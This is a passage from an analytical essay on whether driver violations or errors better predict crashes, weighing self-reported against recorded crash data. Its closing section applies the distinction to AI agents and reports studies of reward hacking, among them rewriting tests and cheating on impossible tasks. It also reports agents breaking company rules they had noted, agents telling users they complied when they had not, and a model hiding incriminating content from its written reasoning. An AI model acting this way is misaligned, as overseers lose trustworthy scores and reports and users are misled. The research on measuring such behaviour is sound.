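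The results also depended on the choice of controls. Stunts and other high-risk behaviour did not predict crashes when the model included a direct effect of age and experience on crashes, but did when the researchers removed that effect. Sexton and colleagues' explanation is that young or inexperienced riders crash more partly because they take obvious risks. If so, controlling for age removes some of the effect that a study of violations is trying to measure. Controlling for age made little difference in the Cohort II regressions, perhaps because most of those drivers were young.

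Later studies of motorcyclists do not consistently find that errors are the strongest predictor of crashes. Chouhan, Kathuria and Sekhar (2023), in their meta-analysis *The motorcycle rider behaviour questionnaire as a predictor of crashes*, found a small but significant correlation of .11 between speed violations and reported crashes, with an interval of .06 to .15. This is close to the .13 for violations among drivers. They concluded that the questionnaire as a whole predicts crashes rather poorly. *Risky motorcycle riding behaviour among young riders in Manipal, India* (2021) likewise found only weak support for a link between the questionnaire's factors and reported crashes.

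Motorcyclists in Britain and India ride on different roads, in different traffic and for different reasons, so the same score may go with different crash risks. The British survey is large enough to show that violations aren't always the better predictor of crashes, but it doesn't show that errors are the better predictor for motorcyclists everywhere.

### Cyclists

*Adaptation and Validity of the Chinese Version of the Bicycle Rider Behaviour* reviews studies of cyclists in which both deliberate violations and some unintended errors went with more reported crashes, but the strongest predictor varied from study to study. The study that introduced the Bicycle Rider Behaviour Questionnaire, for instance, linked crashes to traffic violations, control errors and failures to notice things.

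The length of the scales may affect such comparisons. The Cycling Behaviour Questionnaire, which borrows the DBQ's distinction between errors and violations, has 15 error items but only 8 violation items in the version that *Bicycle Rider Behavior and Crash Involvement in Australia* describes. Longer scales are usually less noisy, so errors may have an advantage there that they lack in the 27-item DBQ, whose error and ordinary violation scales are equally long.

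Better crash data would be hard to find for cyclists. Police and hospital records miss a substantial proportion of their crashes, especially those that involve a single bicycle or cause no serious injury or damage, according to *Personality and Behavioral Predictors of Cyclist Involvement in Crash-Related Conditions*. If a cyclist skids on a wet corner and is only bruised, the crash will probably appear only in a survey. If errors cause more of these minor falls while violations cause more collisions with cars, violations would look more important in official records than in a survey.

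## Recorded crashes and the dispute over self-reports

The correlations of .13 for violations and .09 for errors come from surveys in which drivers described both their behaviour and their crashes. The Swedish researcher Anders af Wåhlberg and his colleagues argue that relying on self-reports for both creates most of the correlation. Researchers can test this by comparing questionnaire answers with independent data, such as police and company records, measured speeds, or video from inside the car.

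### How a survey can create a correlation

Suppose two people drive in exactly the same way, and each has had one crash in the past three years. One remembers the crash and a dozen occasions when she sped, while the other has forgotten the crash and most of the speeding. The first driver will score higher on both violations and crashes only because she remembers more. Drivers seem to forget about a quarter of their crashes each year, in which case a survey that covers three years would miss about a third of them.

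Candour has the same effect, because a driver who wants to look careful may underreport both speeding and crashes. Answering style probably matters less, since "how many crashes have you had?" leaves less room for interpretation than "how often do you speed?" A crash may also remind a driver of similar near misses, and so raise the driver's scores afterwards.

These influences don't have to be strong. If candour correlates .36 with the violations score and .36 with the number of crashes reported, it produces a correlation of .36 × .36 = .13 between the two, even if violations are unrelated to crashes. Candour would then account for 13% of the variation in each. In other fields, estimates of the share of variation in answers that comes from survey methods run from about 16% in marketing to 31% in education, so 13% is plausible, though it seems high for a simple count of crashes.

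Some researchers have measured candour with "lie scales", which ask about small faults that nearly everyone has. Scores on these scales are related to the crashes people report, but not to those in official records.

One DBQ item, about hitting something while reversing, itself describes a crash, so the same event can count as both an error and a crash. De Winter and colleagues examined this double counting in the four Cohort II surveys. The item's correlation with the crash count was .21 on average when both came from the same survey, and .10 when they came from different surveys. The difference is probably due to double counting, which can happen only within one survey. It is a minor problem, because removing the item barely changes the correlation between the whole errors scale and crashes, as described earlier. Comparing different surveys doesn't remove the effect of candour, because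 a driver who is frank in one survey is likely to be frank in the others.

### The critics' case and the replies

Af Wåhlberg argued in a 2009 book that researchers should not use self-reports at all to study why some drivers crash more than others. *Is it finally time to kill self-report outcome measures in road safety?* (2010), a study of young drivers, calls his case strong but "perhaps overstated".

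In *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents* (2011), af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline tested the DBQ against self-reported and recorded crashes in four samples of private and professional drivers. The questionnaire predicted the crashes that drivers reported but not the recorded ones. The researchers pointed out that there were more recorded crashes than self-reported ones, which should have made the recorded crashes easier to predict.

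De Winter and colleagues reply that such samples are too small. A study needs about 460 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .13, and the largest of the four samples had 291. Pooling all four, weighted by size, gives a correlation of .06 between violations and recorded crashes, with a 95% interval from about −.01 to .13. The 2011 results are therefore compatible with no relation, and barely compatible with the correlation found in surveys.

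In a journal exchange the next year, *Commentaries and Responses*, af Wåhlberg, Dorn and colleagues (2012) objected to de Winter and Dodou's first meta-analysis. They accepted that a real association might exist, but thought it "too small to be of any practical or theoretical significance". De Winter and Dodou replied that the rarity of crashes limits how large the correlations can be, and that adding the Cohort II surveys together raises them. They also listed problems with official records, which leave out many crashes.

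The point about records is fair, but combining surveys doesn't answer the critics. It strengthens the effect of any stable trait, and a driver's candour may be as stable as their taste for speed.

The critics' own meta-analysis followed in 2015. For *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman extended de Winter and Dodou's data, partly by asking other researchers for results they had not published. They found several signs that the published correlations were too high:

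- Studies that used reported crashes found much larger effects than studies that used recorded ones.
- Correlations shrank when researchers held exposure constant, and violations predicted crashes strongly only in studies where exposure did too.
- Published effects tended to be larger than unpublished ones, and effects tended to fall over the years, but neither trend was statistically significant.

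Their estimate for violations, below .07, depends on which of these tendencies one corrects for.

De Winter and colleagues had seen a draft and included some of its additional data in their own update. They found little sign of selective publication. If researchers tend to publish small studies only when the results are striking, small studies will show larger correlations than big ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern by estimating how many standard errors the bias adds to each study's result. For violations the estimate was 0.47, which would add about .05 to the correlation in a study of 100 drivers but only .005 in a study of 10,000. This estimate was not significantly different from zero (*p* = .14), and the test showed no sign of bias for errors (*p* = .75). The very large samples also gave correlations similar to the rest, and the correlations did not fall with year of publication.

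That is good evidence against selective publication, but not against common method variance. If candour inflates the correlation in large and small surveys alike, Egger's test will not detect it. The objection about exposure is weaker, at least for Cohort II, where holding mileage constant made little difference.

### The recorded crashes, sample by sample

De Winter and colleagues found only four publications that compared the questionnaire with recorded crashes. The first four rows of the table come from af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline's study.

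| Drivers | Crash records | Violations | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 291 older drivers | State, ten years | .08 | .03 |
| 221 bus drivers | Company, yearly rate | .10 | not given |
| 141 bus drivers | Company, three years | −.01 | not given |
| 115 professional drivers | Company, varying periods | .02 | not given |
| 265 drivers of three-wheeled vehicles | Police, one year | .22 | −.09 |
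| 101 drivers with an average age of 80 | State, five years | −.18 | −.02 |
| 651 motorcyclists | Police | .11 for stunts, −.01 for speeding | −.02 |

The unweighted averages are .04 for violations and −.03 for errors, counting the motorcyclists' two violation scores as one. These averages give the sample of 101 very old drivers as much influence as the sample of 651 motorcyclists. Weighting the samples by size raises the average for violations to about .07 and barely changes the average for errors, which becomes about −.02.

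Most of that increase comes from the study of drivers of three-wheeled vehicles. The researchers recruited one group who had crashed and a comparison group, so crashes were far more common in the sample than on the road, which made a larger correlation possible. Without that study, the weighted average for violations returns to .04. The figures for these drivers and for the motorcyclists also come from regressions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

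Only 24 of the 651 motorcyclists had a recorded crash, and by the ceiling formula even perfect knowledge of their crash liability would give a correlation of only about .19. Drivers in general average about 0.16 recorded crashes over three years, compared with about 0.5 self-reported ones. The ceiling is therefore .37 for recorded crashes and .58 for self-reported ones, and a genuine correlation of .13 with self-reported crashes would shrink to about .08 with recorded ones (.13 × .37 ÷ .58). So the rarity of recorded crashes could explain a good part of the drop, but not in the bus companies' records if those contain more crashes than drivers report.

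### Crashes caught on camera

Instrumented cars avoid many of the gaps in official records. In *The relationship between the Driver Behavior Questionnaire, Sensation Seeking Scale, and recorded crashes*, de Winter, Dreger and colleagues (2018) used data from the Strategic Highway Research Program, an American project that recorded people's everyday driving. They had questionnaire answers from 2,737 drivers, whom the project followed for an average of 1.3 years. These drivers had also reported their crashes from the previous three years, so recorded and self-reported crashes can be compared for the same people.

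In this study, the DBQ items formed three groups, which the researchers called violations, slips and lapses. The table gives rank correlations for all three and for the Sensation Seeking Scale, another questionnaire the drivers filled in.

| | Violations | Slips | Lapses | Sensation seeking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes reported, previous three years | .13 | .10 | .09 | .10 |
| All recorded crashes | .06 | .04 | .05 | .10 |
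| Recorded crashes serious enough to report to police, except the worst | .06 | .02 | −.01 | .05 |
| Most severe recorded crashes | .02 | .00 | .00 | .02 |
| Recorded near-crashes | .20 | .04 | .03 | .20 |

The correlation between violations and crashes is half as large for recorded crashes as for reported ones. The drop can't be due to recorded crashes being rarer, because these drivers averaged 0.61 recorded crashes each, about twice the 0.32 they reported.

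One possible explanation is that most of the crashes the cameras recorded were trivial. About five in six were too minor to report to the police, and a tendency to speed may have little to do with scraping a bollard. The results for more serious crashes give this some support. Drivers averaged only 0.066 of the police-reportable crashes in the third row, which puts the ceiling on the correlation at about .25. Given that ceiling, the observed correlation of .06 implies a correlation of about .24 with the underlying liability, close to the .22 that the surveys imply. But each correlation in the table could be off by about .04 either way, so the implied figure could be from about .1 to .4.

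The results for sensation seeking fit the critics' explanation better. If trivial crashes diluted the correlations, sensation seeking should also predict recorded crashes less well than reported ones. Yet it correlates .10 with both, while all three DBQ scores lose roughly half their correlation when recorded crashes are used. This is what we would expect if drivers' memory and candour about their own driving affect both the DBQ and the crash report, but have less effect on questions about their general tastes. *Personality versus traffic accidents*, a meta-analysis by the critics af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman, is consistent with this. It found that personality tests predict crashes weakly, but found no effect of common method variance on them. However, the two crash counts cover different periods, so part of the drop in the DBQ correlations might reflect changes in how people drove.

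Violations predict near-crashes much better, with a correlation of .20. Drivers with high violation scores drove further during the study, but the correlation is still .15 for near-crashes per mile. They also took corners harder, with correlations of .21 for left turns and .24 for right turns. Their harder cornering may partly explain the correlation with near-crashes, since researchers often find near-crashes by searching the video for abrupt manoeuvres. A driver who habitually brakes late and corners fast might have more recorded near-crashes without coming any closer to a crash. De Winter and colleagues say future research should examine how well near-crashes stand in for crashes.

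### Speed and traffic offences

Measured speed is a better test than recorded crashes of whether the violations score reflects real behaviour, because every trip provides data. In the 2015 update, de Winter and colleagues combined 20 samples totalling 6,353 drivers and found that violations correlated .24 with recorded speed (95% interval .22 to .27). Errors correlated −.08 with speed in 16 samples, so drivers who reported more errors drove slightly more slowly, if anything.

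Those figures come from a fixed-effect model, which assumes that the true correlation is the same in every study and so gives large studies most of the weight. The result for violations is dominated by one British study of 5,047 drivers, which found a correlation of .23. Researchers had measured those drivers' speeds at the roadside without the drivers noticing. A random-effects model, which gives smaller studies more weight, puts the average at .28.

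Common method variance cannot explain these correlations, because the drivers did not report the speeds. But a correlation of .24 means the violations score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in speed, even though several of its items are about speeding. In the same British study, a single question about whether people drove faster or slower than others correlated .21 with their measured speed, nearly as much as the whole scale.

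Two later studies also find a real but limited connection. Thomas, Welsh and Morris analysed 1.46 million kilometres of everyday driving by 96 people. The violations and errors scores were both clearly related to speed, but explained much less of it than traffic and other conditions did. Drivers' answers about their choice of speed seldom matched what they did, and people who gave different answers often drove in much the same way. *Over-speeding trend across self-reported driving aberrant behaviors* (Grasso and Tagliabue, 2022) found that, among 79 young adults in a moped simulator, those who reported more aberrant behaviour also went faster and exceeded the speed limit more.

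Martinussen and others used the DBQ and a questionnaire about driving skill to sort 3,683 drivers into four groups, in a study discussed in the 2018 paper by de Winter and colleagues. In the group with the most violations, 22.4% had a recorded traffic offence, compared with about 8% on average in the other three. Recorded crashes did not differ between the groups. But only 1.1% of all the drivers had a recorded crash in six years, including just six or seven drivers in the high-violation group. With so few crashes, the study could easily have missed a large difference in risk.

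Researchers can also leave out questionnaires and test whether drivers with more traffic offences have more crashes. A meta-analysis of 99 studies found an average correlation of .18 between the two, over periods averaging 3.2 years. The correlation was stronger among younger drivers, as it is for DBQ violations. It was also stronger when drivers reported their own offences and crashes, even after allowing for how many crashes they had, which is more evidence of common method variance. The correlation was weaker but still present when both figures came from police or state records. De Winter and colleagues cite two analyses in which citations correlated .12 and .17 with police-recorded crashes.

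Offence records are also biased. People who drive more get more tickets and have more crashes, and people who drive where the police are watching get more tickets. A crash can also lead to a ticket, much as one bump while reversing can count twice in the DBQ. In a large Californian study, the correlation between citations and crashes was .27, and fell to .23 when the researchers excluded citations that arose from a crash.

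### Errors that cameras can see

Drivers report their own errors unreliably, so the weak correlations for errors may be due more to the questionnaire than to the errors themselves. Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues, in *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers’ Crash Risk During the First Year* (2020), avoided this problem by watching learners on video. They put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 Virginian teenagers within three weeks of their getting a learner's permit, and later followed 82 of them for up to a year of driving alone. The researchers counted the errors in a 30-second clip from every five minutes of each learner's first and last ten hours of practice. They used the sensors to count abrupt manoeuvres such as hard braking.

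In the year after the driving test, 28 of the teenagers had a total of 49 crashes that damaged property or were serious enough to report to the police. Ehsani and colleagues compared the teenagers' crash rates per hour of driving. They scaled each measure so that one unit equals the difference between a teenager at the 25th percentile and one at the 75th.

| One step higher on | Rate of first crash multiplied by | 95% interval |
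| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensation seeking | 1.67 | 1.08 to 2.57 |
| Abrupt manoeuvres as a learner | 1.27 | 1.12 to 1.43 |
| Performance errors in the first ten hours | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.86 |

Learners who made more errors carrying out manoeuvres at the start later crashed at less than half the rate of those who made fewer. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that errors made during practice, with a parent in the car, may teach people to drive more safely. Another possibility is that some parents took their children onto harder roads from the beginning, which both caused more errors and prepared them better.

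The result is fragile because the researchers chose the best combination from a long list of possible predictors, and with only 28 first crashes, such a search can find patterns that are partly due to chance. The result also concerns the errors beginners made under supervision, not those they made once they drove alone. Abrupt manoeuvres are also not the same as violations.

### What remains without self-reported crashes

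The link between DBQ violations and crashes looks real but about half as strong as the surveys suggest. The camera study's figure of .06 is below the critics' limit of .07, and it comes from 2,737 drivers, while the largest of the seven older samples had 651. Af Wåhlberg and his colleagues are probably right about the size of the link. It may still matter, because offence records suggest that rule-breaking itself is more closely tied to crashes than the questionnaire's rough measure of it is.

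The claim that violations predict crashes better than errors do loses more support. Violations predict crashes slightly better in the seven older samples, but for all crashes caught on camera the figures are .06 for violations, .04 for slips and .05 for lapses. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. If the true gap is about .02, and the two scores overlap as much as they do in Cohort II, researchers would need crash recordings from roughly 20,000 drivers to detect it reliably.

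## Why errors can cause most crashes while violations better predict who has them

Researchers who investigate individual crashes attribute most of them to errors. In surveys that compare drivers, however, violations predict crashes slightly better than errors do (correlations of .13 and .09). Both findings can be true because investigators look for what went wrong in a particular crash, while the correlations measure how drivers who crash differ from drivers who don't.

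### What crash investigators find

*Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1977) reports on several years of crashes in Monroe County, Indiana. When the police heard of a crash, technicians went straight to the scene, interviewed the drivers and measured skid marks. They investigated 2,258 crashes this way. A team with specialists in human behaviour, car engineering and crash reconstruction then examined 420 of them in depth.

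The team called something a cause if the crash would not have happened without it, so one crash could have several causes. They called a cause "definite" if they had no doubt about it and "probable" if they were about 80% confident. Human factors were a definite cause of 70.7% of the crashes and at least a probable cause of 92.6%. The table shows the five most common human factors.

| Human cause, in-depth team | Definite | Definite or probable |
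| --- | --- | --- |
| Failing to look properly | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| Excessive speed | 7.9% | 16.9% |
| Inattention | 9.8% | 15.0% |
| Wrong evasive action | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| Distraction inside the car | 5.7% | 9.0% |

The 92.6% covers more than crashes caused by errors in the DBQ's sense. Treat and colleagues classed all excessive speed as a "decision error", whether the driver chose to speed or misjudged a bend, and their total also includes drink-driving. De Winter and colleagues put the share of crashes that involve an unintentional error at about 50%, based on the Indiana study, Storie's British study and a 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues, who filmed people's everyday driving.

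Storie (1977), in *Male and female car drivers*, studied 2,654 drivers involved in 2,036 crashes over four years and judged about 60% of the drivers to be at fault. The women tended to get distracted or miss hazards, while the men were more likely to have been drinking, driving too fast or taking risks. For men and women combined, about 23% of the drivers at fault had been going too fast for the conditions.

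Even among young drivers, who have a reputation for recklessness, most crashes seem to start with errors. McKnight and McKnight (2003), in *Young novice drivers*, analysed written descriptions of more than 2,000 crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19 in two American states. Failing to look ahead, to the side or behind played a part in about 43% of the crashes, inattention in 23%, and failing to adjust speed to the conditions in 21%. Speeds above 70 mph played a part in only 1.5%.

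Kuipers and colleagues conclude from this analysis that errors, not violations, caused about 87% of young drivers' crashes. That conclusion is too strong, because the 87% includes the failures to adjust speed, some of which may have been deliberate.

Police records show a similar pattern. According to UK government statistics, police in Britain recorded a driver's error or reaction as a factor in 73% of crashes in 2014, and "injudicious action", which includes speeding and following too closely, in 23%.

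All these figures probably understate the role of violations. A driver has less to lose by admitting "I didn't see him" than by admitting to speeding, and an officer at the roadside may have little evidence beyond the driver's account. The UK government's *Contributory factors in fatal collisions* used the factors that police forces had assigned to fatal crashes in 2021 after further investigation. Over a third of these crashes had a speed-related factor, compared with about a quarter in the original records.

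Investigators also know that a crash occurred when they judge what caused it. Treat and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew the outcome of a case thought it had been more predictable than it was. An investigator may therefore be too quick to blame a crash on a brief glance away, when the same glance did no harm on other days. Treat and colleagues warn that removing a factor would not necessarily prevent the percentage of crashes they attributed to it.

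### A cause that all drivers share

Treat and colleagues considered defining a cause as anything associated with a higher risk of crashing. They pointed out that being young or driving an old car would then count as a cause. These characteristics can help an insurer predict who will crash without explaining any particular crash. Something can also be necessary for every crash but useless for predicting who will crash, if all drivers do it equally often.

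Suppose that 1,000 drivers each make 1,000 errors in three years. For 800 of the drivers, each error has a 0.0002 probability of causing a crash. The other 200 habitually speed and follow closely, and for them the probability is 0.0006.

| | Violators | Other drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of drivers | 200 | 800 |
| Errors per driver | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected crashes per driver | 0.6 | 0.2 |
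| Expected crashes in the group | 120 | 160 |
| Share of the group with no crash | 55% | 82% |

Every crash involves an error, but all the drivers make the same number of errors, so we can't predict who will crash by counting them. Knowing who commits violations helps, because violators make up a fifth of the drivers but have 43% of the crashes.

If the violators drove like everyone else, they would have 40 crashes instead of 120, so about 80 of the 280 crashes would not have happened without the violations. An investigator who judged every case correctly would find an error in all 280 crashes and a violation among the causes of only 29%. Crash investigations can therefore find far more errors than violations even when violations better predict who crashes.

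Even here, the correlation between being a violator and the number of crashes is modest. By the same reasoning as for the ceiling on correlations, the variance in crashes has two parts:

- The difference between the groups contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.0256.
- Luck contributes about 0.28, the average number of crashes per driver.

The correlation is therefore √(0.0256 ÷ 0.3056), or about .29, even though violators have three times the risk. More than half of the violators have no crash in the three years, and about 145 of the 235 drivers who crash are not violators.

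Real drivers differ in how many errors they make. Suppose the number averages 1,000 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 200. An exact count of each driver's errors would then correlate about .10 with crashes. If a questionnaire's violation score correlated .45 with being a violator, and its mistakes were unrelated to crashes, the .29 correlation would shrink to .13. These inputs are invented, so they don't explain the survey results, but they show that correlations of about that size can occur even when every crash involves an error.

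In McKnight and McKnight's study of young drivers, the errors that commonly caused crashes didn't distinguish high-risk drivers from safer ones. Sixteen-year-old beginners crash about ten times as often per mile as adults, and research that separates experience from age finds that crash rates fall by about two-thirds in the first 500 miles. Yet first-year drivers and more experienced teenagers differed little in the types of error behind their crashes, so it would be hard to tell from the crash descriptions alone which group was at greater risk.

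The best predictor may also not be the best target for prevention. In the example, halving everyone's errors would prevent 140 crashes, while ending all the violations would prevent 80. The same arithmetic would apply to any group of operators who all make errors, including AI agents. The remedy for an error also doesn't have to involve the person who makes it. In 1977, Treat and colleagues suggested radar-operated brakes to deal with inattention.

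### How a violation makes an error more dangerous

The example assumes that an error is three times as likely to end in a crash if the driver habitually speeds and follows closely. Reason explained such differences by arguing that breaking a safety rule, though often harmless in itself, brings people closer to the limits of safe operation, where errors are more likely and harder to correct. At Chernobyl, for example, disabling the safety systems left the plant less protected against the operators' errors.

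On the road, the margin for error is often time. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed and can brake equally hard. When the front car brakes, the driver behind avoids it only if she starts braking before the time gap between the cars runs out. If she needs one second to react, a two-second gap lets her look at the radio for another second. With a gap of 1.2 seconds, looking away for longer than 0.2 seconds can cause a crash. She may glance at the radio equally often in both cases, and so make the same number of errors, but more of them are dangerous with the shorter gap.

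Speed reduces the margin in a similar way and also makes a crash worse. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. From 50 km/h, the car stops in about 28 metres. From 60 km/h, it needs about 37 metres and is still moving at 40 km/h after the first 28. If the driver notices a pedestrian late, only 28 metres away, the extra 10 km/h can turn a near miss into a serious injury.

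The power model estimates how much such differences matter across a whole road:

crashes after = crashes before × (new average speed ÷ old average speed)^*n*.

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed the model from the effects of changes in speed limits. He set *n* at 2 for all crashes with injuries, 3 for those with serious or fatal injuries, and 4 for fatal crashes. If the average speed on a road rises by 5%, from 80 to 84 km/h, the model predicts about 10% more injury crashes (1.05² = 1.10) and 22% more fatal crashes (1.05⁴ = 1.22). Later estimates of the exponents vary with the type of road and tend to be lower in towns.

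Crash records also suggest that violations matter more in severe crashes. Transport Scotland's *Article 2* lists excessive or inappropriate speed as a factor in 10% of all crashes in 2018 but 16% of fatal ones. In part of the Indiana study, 88% of crashes involving alcohol injured or killed someone, compared with 34% of all crashes. Alcohol impairs drivers in several ways, so this difference isn't only due to a smaller margin. But most crashes are minor. Of those in the Indiana study, 70% to 80% only damaged property, and McKnight and McKnight's finding that errors predominate concerns non-fatal crashes. Counting all crashes equally therefore understates the harm violations do.

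### Are violations a cause or only a marker?

Violations could also predict crashes without causing them. De Winter and colleagues note that speed and crashes could both result from something else, such as age, mileage or masculinity. Treat and colleagues found that drivers with poor personal and social adjustment were more likely to be involved in crashes. Such people might speed more and pay less attention, in which case making them slow down would do little for their safety.

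In Cohort II, age, sex and mileage explained little of the link between violations and reported crashes. But high violators may also do more of their driving at night or in heavy traffic, which those controls don't capture. The Manchester research found that high violators are in more crashes they didn't cause. That fits this explanation, but drivers who leave a small safety margin are also less able to avoid other people's errors. Crashes in which another driver hits the respondent's stationary car would be a better test. If high violators have more of those, they probably spend more time in dangerous traffic.

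Changes in speed limits provide stronger evidence that speeding causes crashes. When a limit falls and traffic slows, the same sort of people still use the road, with the same personalities and habits of attention. If crashes then fall by more than they do on similar roads where the limit stayed the same, the lower speed is the likely reason. But this evidence concerns the average speed of traffic, so it doesn't show how much of the difference in crashes between high and low violators comes from their violations and how much from other traits.

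To find out, researchers could compare each driver's speed just before a crash with his usual speed on the same stretch of road in similar conditions. If speeding is dangerous in itself, drivers should have been going faster than usual before their crashes. A better test would be to fit speed limiters to the cars of a random half of habitual speeders. In the example, limiters and enforced gaps for all 200 violators would cut their expected crashes from 120 to 40 if the violations cause the whole difference in risk, but would leave the total at about 120 if the violations are only a marker.

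## Errors and violations in AI agents as capability rises

Newer AI agents fail less often on tasks of a given length, but the evidence on whether they break more rules is mixed. In some tests the most capable models break rules more often than older ones did, while in others a newer model rarely breaks them.

Many of these tests check for reward hacking, which is getting a high score on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt many tasks and making the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. If the score for a coding task depends only on whether the program passes a set of tests, an agent that rewrites the tests will score as well as one that fixes the program, and training will reinforce both behaviours.

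### Telling an agent's violation from its error

Unlike a driver filling in the DBQ, an agent leaves a record that other people can check: its instructions, the files it opened, the commands it ran and, usually, some written reasoning. A failure in that record is probably a violation if it meets three conditions:

1. The instructions stated the rule, the agent read it elsewhere before acting, or the agent can state it when asked.
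2. The agent's reasoning at the time, or its answers afterwards, identify the act as a breach of the rule.
3. The act helped to complete the task or raise the score.

An agent that deletes the wrong folder and gains nothing by it has probably made a slip. This classification depends only on what the agent wrote and did, so it doesn't require the agent to have intentions in the sense that a driver does.

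Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave agents office tasks that nobody could complete without breaking a company rule. In one run, a payment needed two signatures and had only one. The agent noted that a special payment method was meant for another purpose, then used it anyway. In 98.3% of 1,016 violations of rules in company documents, the text of the rule had appeared in front of the agent before it first used a work tool. Another AI model read a sample of 98 violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

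Other cases are harder to classify. METR, a research group that tests AI models, describes a task in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) in which agents were allowed only a few operations but often used forbidden ones and scored well. METR left this task out of its list of reward hacks because the agents might have forgotten the instruction. On another task, agents looked for an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, although the attempt also involved a mistake.

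An agent's later answers can help distinguish violations from errors. METR asked OpenAI's o3 model ten times whether one of its plans to cheat matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its shortcut was acceptable, so those cases may have been misunderstandings.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge records of their own misconduct. Each model rated between 61% and 96% of its misconduct as unethical. But recognising a breach afterwards doesn't prove that the agent recognised it at the time, and a driver who realises halfway across a junction that the light was red has made an error rather than committed a violation.

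Written reasoning is better evidence because it comes before the act, but it may be incomplete. METR (2025) gave models clues to the answers to problems. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always revealed that it had used it. Models may still take simpler shortcuts without writing about them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If an agent writes "this isn't allowed" and goes ahead, that is therefore good evidence of a violation, but an agent may also take a rule into account without mentioning it.

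A DBQ for agents would probably work badly, because agents often don't disclose their violations. Lee and colleagues' AI judge also read what agents told the user after 178 violations. The agent claimed to have complied with the rule in 60 of these reports and disclosed the violation in only 67, often with a justification.

### How far errors have fallen

The best-known evidence that agents make fewer errors is METR's "time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives each model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the length of task that the model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which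 hardly affects the trend.

A longer horizon means fewer failures on a task of any fixed length. The relation is roughly

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, a model with a one-hour horizon fails half of all one-hour tasks, and a model with an eight-hour horizon fails about 16% of them.

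A failed task is not exactly an error in the DBQ's sense. An agent may fail because it lacks knowledge, or succeed after making and correcting a dozen slips. The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear answers, so agents may have improved less at work that is harder to score. METR considers estimates above about 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

Cheating has made the measure less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mainly on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

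| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The usual method may be too harsh, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting the cheating as success is too generous. So for this model, we can't measure errors well without first deciding how to count violations.

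Other tests on fixed tasks also show improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports that Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Cheating in METR's tests

METR reported in 2025 that o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks and in about 30% of runs on a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, it eventually did so in every run. The research tasks were harder, but they also let the agent see the whole scoring program, which made the scoring easier to get around. The same model's violation rate can therefore be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on what the task allows.

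These figures probably leave out some cases. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another AI model read the records. When it used both methods on runs by an older model, it found five cases, but only two turned up in both searches.

Clear instructions made little difference. METR tested o3 with several added instructions, including one not to cheat, and ran it 20 times with each. o3 still planned to reward-hack in most runs. People who attempted METR's tasks for comparison could earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and METR occasionally saw that.

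The evidence that cheating is rising is weaker than the evidence that it occurs. In 2025, METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, but it had not measured each model's overall rate. A year later, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. That comparison covers only one set of tasks, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how much models cheat.

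OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-5.6 also acknowledges cheating.

### Tasks that cannot be completed within the rules

In ordinary tests, a skilled agent may follow the rules only because it has no need to break them. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing coding tasks and altered the tests so that no program could both pass them and do what the written description required. They changed one expected answer in some tasks and added a second test that contradicted the first in others. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed, so they counted any pass as cheating.

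On tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test expected the wrong answer and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. The lower figure is the safer measure of violations, because an agent may mistake a single wrong test for the real requirement but can hardly do so with two contradictory tests. On short programming puzzles where one test expected the wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

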